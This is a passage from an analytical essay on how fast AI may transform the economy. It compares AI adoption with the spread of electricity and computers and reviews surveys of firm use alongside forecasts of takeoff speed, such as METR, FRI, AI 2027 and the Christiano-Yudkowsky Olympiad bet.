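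A firm needs only an internet connection and a subscription to use AI, so it does not have to wait for power lines or loans. It still has to reorganise its work. The history of electricity is therefore good evidence that reorganisation can take a long time, but a poor guide to how long adoption takes overall.

David also notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after adoption has passed the halfway mark. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Each equal increase in adoption also cuts average costs by a larger percentage, because those costs are already lower. If a new method halves costs, raising its share of production from 10% to 20% cuts average costs by 5.3%, while going from 50% to 60% cuts them by 6.7%. Weak early productivity growth is therefore normal even for a technology that later proves very valuable.

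### Newer technologies arrive sooner

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They used the shape of each country's usage curve to estimate its "adoption lag", the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in that country. They dated steamships and motor ships from a 1788 patent and estimated that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

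The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published two years later. The lag was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for technologies invented ten years later. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

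| Technology | Year counted as its invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

If lags had kept falling by 4.3 years per decade after the personal computer, they would have reached zero for technologies invented around 2006, so the trend can't continue in that form. The exceptions also show that it isn't a law. Solar power had a longer lag than electricity, partly because its lag is measured from a laboratory device that was far from competitive. The 4G figure overstates the speed of adoption because it counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Each mobile network could also build on the masts and customers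 of the one before.

A technology's arrival in a country also doesn't mean that people there use it heavily. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how much they use them. The internet reached countries after an average of only six years, but Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. AI has already arrived almost everywhere, so we can infer little from shrinking adoption lags about how soon people will use it for most of their work.

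### Why productivity can fall first

Heavy use of a new technology may not raise measured productivity at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology requires a lot of investment that statisticians don't count, such as redesigning work and training staff. They expect measured productivity to dip or stagnate before it rises, a pattern they call the "productivity J-curve". *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies the same reasoning to AI.

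Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The next year, ten of them spend all their time reorganising the firm around AI, and output falls to 90. Official figures show a 10% fall in productivity because they leave out the new way of working that the ten employees created. In the third year, everybody returns to production and output reaches 120. Productivity appears to rise by a third, although some of that gain is the return on the previous year's uncounted investment.

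The J-curve is plausible, but it can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result. If the ten employees had wasted their year, the figures for that year would look the same. David, an optimist about computers, accepted that firms can put resources into "blind alleys" and that a productivity revival was not guaranteed.

His account of personal computers suggests one way this can happen. In the 1980s, general-purpose PCs displaced machines built only for word processing, and office workers produced much better-looking documents. But firms tended to start with whatever required the least reorganisation. Many used PCs as expensive terminals for their existing mainframes, and PCs did little to change how groups worked together. A chatbot that helps staff write smoother emails could spread as widely and have as little effect on a firm's output.

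### Use and spending

AI has spread widely. In October 2025, almost three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI said that 800 million people used the chatbot every week. That was about a tenth of the world's population, and most users paid nothing.

Business use of AI looks much lower in official data than in a recent survey of executives. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms were using it. Timing can't explain the difference, because the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. A likelier explanation is that most American firms are tiny, so a count that weights every firm equally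 will come out lower than a survey that reaches larger companies.

Revenue is harder to inflate with casual use, but some of the latest figures come from unnamed sources. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Press reports put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. A jump that large within seven weeks is reason for caution, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single unnamed source cited by Reuters.

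If these reports are roughly right, the two companies have a combined annual revenue of $105 billion to $135 billion. By Christiano's revenue test, that multiplies the odds of gradual takeoff by about three. This revenue is still only about 0.1% of world output.

### Depth of use and effect

Executives themselves use AI very little. In the same survey, more than two-thirds of them used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, who ran the survey, also asked what AI had done to their firms over the previous three years. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity. (An earlier version, from February 2026, put the share of firms reporting no effect at "over 80%".)

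The executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. That would be a useful gain, but it would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Even the economists' relatively low threshold for transformative AI is productivity growth of roughly 3 to 5% a year. The executives' employees instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

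These answers predate most of 2026's progress in agents. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. However, only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, no more than the year before. This is a crude measure, since a company whose gain grows from 1% to 5% of profit counts the same in both years. But if agents were transforming many firms for the first time, the share should have risen.

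Effects on jobs are also small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives and found little sign that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Firms were also moving away from routine clerical jobs and towards skilled technical ones.

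Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers use AI far more than most workers do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products in ways that releases don't capture. Still, the result fits Narayanan's point that writing code is only part of a programmer's job. It also suggests a limit outside the job, since people have only so much time to try new software.

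### AI's adoption curve against electricity's

Comparing the speed of AI adoption with electricity's requires choosing a start date for each. If we count from electricity's first use in a factory in 1883, it took about 25 years to reach 22% of factory power, around 1908. The share of American firms using AI is now also 22%. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached that share in under four years, nearly seven times as fast.

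But electricity's 22% was a share of all factory power, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses AI for one small task. The share of working time spent using AI is a closer match. The executives' 1.5 hours come to about 4% of a 40-hour week, a level that electricity reached around 1898, after 15 years. The table shows how both comparisons change with the starting date.

| Start of AI's clock | Years until 22% of US firms used AI (electricity took 25) | Years until AI filled 4% of executives' week (electricity took 15) |
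|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s: banks use neural networks to read cheques | About 31 | About 30 |
| 2012: a neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 | 13 |
| 2017: researchers publish the transformer | 9 | 8 |
| 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Under 4 | 3 |

AI can therefore seem to have spread several times as fast as electricity or only half as fast, depending on the starting date. The cheque readers are arguably the closest match for the first factory motor, since both were early commercial uses of an immature technology. But modern language models can do so much more that 2017 or 2022 seems a better starting date for judging how they will spread.

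Another method avoids having to choose a starting date by comparing how fast the two technologies moved through the same range. On a standard S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage each year. For AI, it went from 18:82 to 22:78 in eight months, a rate of about 45% a year. For electricity, it went from 11:89 in 1904 to 25:75 in 1909, or about 22% a year. Measured by the logarithm of this ratio, AI is spreading about 1.9 times as fast. Because the Census figures are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4, before allowing for sampling error.

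At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029. The history of electricity gives reason to distrust this forecast, because the same calculation made in 1909 would have predicted that electricity would reach a 50% share by about 1915, some five years too early.

David had the same difficulty with computers. By one measure, they rose from 0.5% to 38% of equipment services in 18 years, while electricity took 25 years to make the same rise in its share of factory power. When he counted only the motors that drove machines on the factory floor, both technologies' shares grew by about 26% a year. He cautioned that the close match is probably a coincidence and that nobody can predict one technology's path from another's history.

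### What slow effects say about sub-general systems

Today's sub-general systems do not yet have economic effects near the size that the gradual view ultimately requires. Christiano's slow takeoff requires economic growth of about 19% a year. Even if all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue were new output from the past year, it would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to growth, and the required rate is nearly 200 times that.

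That gap damages his view less than it seems to. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and if AI's contribution tripled every year, it would grow more than 200-fold in five years. AI could produce figures like these in 2026 whether it is on its way to transforming the economy or will level off at a few per cent of output. The figures do count against the view that AI would transform ordinary firms as soon as it matched experts on tests.

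Slow effects are also compatible with a sudden jump in ability, since Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its trend until the end. They are compatible with an explosion driven by automated research too, because it would begin inside a few companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that could replace human researchers at equal cost from AI that has replaced them, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs. Surveys of ordinary firms therefore provide almost no evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

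It is harder to tell whether AI can already do much more than firms ask of it. Executives who use it for 1.5 hours a week have hardly tested what it could do for them, which suggests that it could do more. But programmers have adopted AI heavily, and the number of finished software products has grown far less than the amount of code. In October 2026, OpenAI's own agents still failed at most real research tasks of four to eight hours. So at least part of the shortfall comes from what AI can't yet do reliably, and more adoption alone wouldn't remove it.

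Rapid progress in AI's abilities might even delay the benefits of adopting it. David argued that constant innovation in personal computers disrupted the routines that make work efficient, and that less skilled users lost a lot of time learning each new system. An electric motor in 1929 did much the same job as one in 1899, so a manufacturer could redesign a factory around it and use that design for decades. A firm that spends two years reorganising around today's AI agents may find that their successors need a different arrangement, so firms have a good reason to wait.

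## What forecasters expect and how earlier predictions fared

How long a firm should wait before reorganising depends on how quickly AI will change. Most published forecasts don't help with this because they only give a date for some kind of advanced AI, which could arrive after decades of gradual improvement or a few months of rapid change. A smaller number of forecasters have estimated how likely different speeds are, and some of their earlier predictions can now be checked.

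### Odds of a threefold speed-up

The most direct forecast comes from a small pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports the answers of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. They estimated the probability that "effective compute" would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

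Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. It measures how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If a company uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much as before for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

A threefold speed-up would fit a year of progress into four months, which is much milder than most descriptions of an intelligence explosion. But the two years have to begin by January 2027, and if 2027 has only a normal year's progress, 2028 must have five years' worth. Someone who expects an explosion in 2030 could therefore still give a low answer.

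If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold speed-up in time at 20.5%, and the median superforecaster would put it at 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would consider the speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two different answers could move these medians a lot.

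### From automated research to superintelligence

Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself", and a 30% chance for 2027. He argues that AI mostly advances when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, and that AI can already do much of this work. He expects the rest to take longer because research also needs some creativity. If no frontier model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

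Clark forecasts who will do the research, but not how fast it will go. He thinks uncreative AI could improve itself, but more slowly than creative AI. His 60% is compatible with the METR experts' 20%, because if a model first trained its successor in late 2028, there would be almost no time left for a threefold speed-up before 2029.

The group behind *AI 2027* forecasts the speed of what comes next. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the time between two milestones:

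- An automated coder can replace an AI project's entire coding staff.
- A superintelligence is further above the best people than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all mental tasks.

The forecaster Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year and a 60% chance that it lasts less than three, which leaves 40% for a slower takeoff or none at all. His median is about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about one.

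The fastest simulated takeoffs usually depend on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. AI's research taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, or the intelligence explosion may slow down until more chips are available. The simulations gave only a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the rest of the economy. His forecast therefore relies partly on the wider economic feedback that Christiano and the economists emphasise.

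These intervals also depend on the milestone from which they are measured. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* started from a "superhuman coder", efficient enough that 5% of a company's computing power could run 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast. A company might automate all its coding well before its AI met that standard, and a takeoff measured from that earlier point would look longer.

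### How large an effect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Since an agricultural revolution would meet Karnofsky's definition, the experts' figures for levels 9 and 10 together imply roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The superforecasters' answers imply about 32%.

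This question is about the size of AI's effect and sets only a loose limit on its speed. A 2025 survey of the panel came closer to asking about speed, with slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised the survey for making people choose among only three scenarios.

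Many readers also misunderstood the result. FRI revised *Introducing LEAP* to clarify that the 23% for rapid progress was a share of panelists, not a probability. The two differ because a forecaster could be certain of a borderline outcome and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

### The Olympiad bet

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021, they struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected fairly steady growth for some time. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that takeoff would be slow, as defined by Christiano's doubling test. That was about four points lower than before the debate, although neither had produced much new evidence.

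Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually chose to forecast AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold.

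Yudkowsky won. If we take Christiano's probability of an AI winning gold as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so an observer who had trusted both men equally should now favour him by two to one on questions like this. If no AI had won gold, the same observer should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

The bet is much weaker evidence about sudden jumps. Both men thought gold was unlikely, so the result mainly shows that both underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Progress can be faster than expected and still be smooth. DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold that year, so the 2025 result followed a near miss. Astral Codex Ten found no clear link between the question and the larger dispute, and advised updating only "a little" towards Yudkowsky if AI won, which still seems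 about right.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The graders preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

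The individual results vary a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario had AI reaching 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation rose more slowly than predicted.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory. Compared with the trajectory the forecasters had originally published, which contained an error, it grew at only 0.66 times the pace.
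- The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, instead of the predicted three to nine.

The close race is some evidence against one project running away from the others, at least before AI does most of the research.

AI's contribution to AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. But the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before the scenario began. One of them wrote in a reply at Second Thoughts that the low score is due more to this revision than to slow growth since then. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration is also 1.9 times, but it includes the effect of additional chips and staff, so it doesn't confirm the prediction.

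*AI 2027* predicted a takeoff in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. This assumes that slower progress before the takeoff leads to a proportionally slower takeoff. Grading the 2025 predictions tested only the progress before the takeoff, and the feedback loop could still be much stronger or weaker than in the scenario.

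### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts had badly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. According to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

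The miss is less dramatic than it looks. A commenter on FRI's page points out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Other forecasts did better. The table shows median predictions from the panel's experts and from a separate survey about 2025. Some of the results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

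| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Forecasters were too cautious more often than too bold. FRI had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests, and people in the 2025 survey predicted only about half the AI companies' actual combined revenue. These errors are a reason to raise their odds of a speed-up somewhat. But mistakes about next year's scores don't show that forecasters are equally wrong about a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed.

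### Why forecasters with the same data disagree

The disagreement begins with the choice of past events to compare AI with. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and Bitcoin, while Christiano prefers chess programs, ships and the Industrial Revolution. Even a single comparison can support either view. Seven million years separate humans from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, which is a long time but only about 1.4% of the time since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history up to 2021 is less than a year. Astral Codex Ten, which did this calculation, calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

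Forecasters also disagree about the feedback loop. CSET describes some experts who see AI's growing role in research as a sign of full automation, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. A detailed model doesn't remove this disagreement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that one of them can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and the record is too short to tell which. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, which leaves similar room for judgement about what happens after the automated coder arrives.

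Forecasters disagree most about how much advanced AI abilities would affect the world. In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters moved close together on the odds of faster AI progress when they imagined AI beating people at month-long research projects. They still disagreed widely about the odds of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration in AI progress. Experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would already mean general AI, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back AI's effects.

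We can't use past accuracy to decide which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from a 2022 contest with 169 participants and found them equally accurate overall. Those questions all came due by mid-2025, and FRI says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it will need the contest's 2030 results to learn how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over longer periods.
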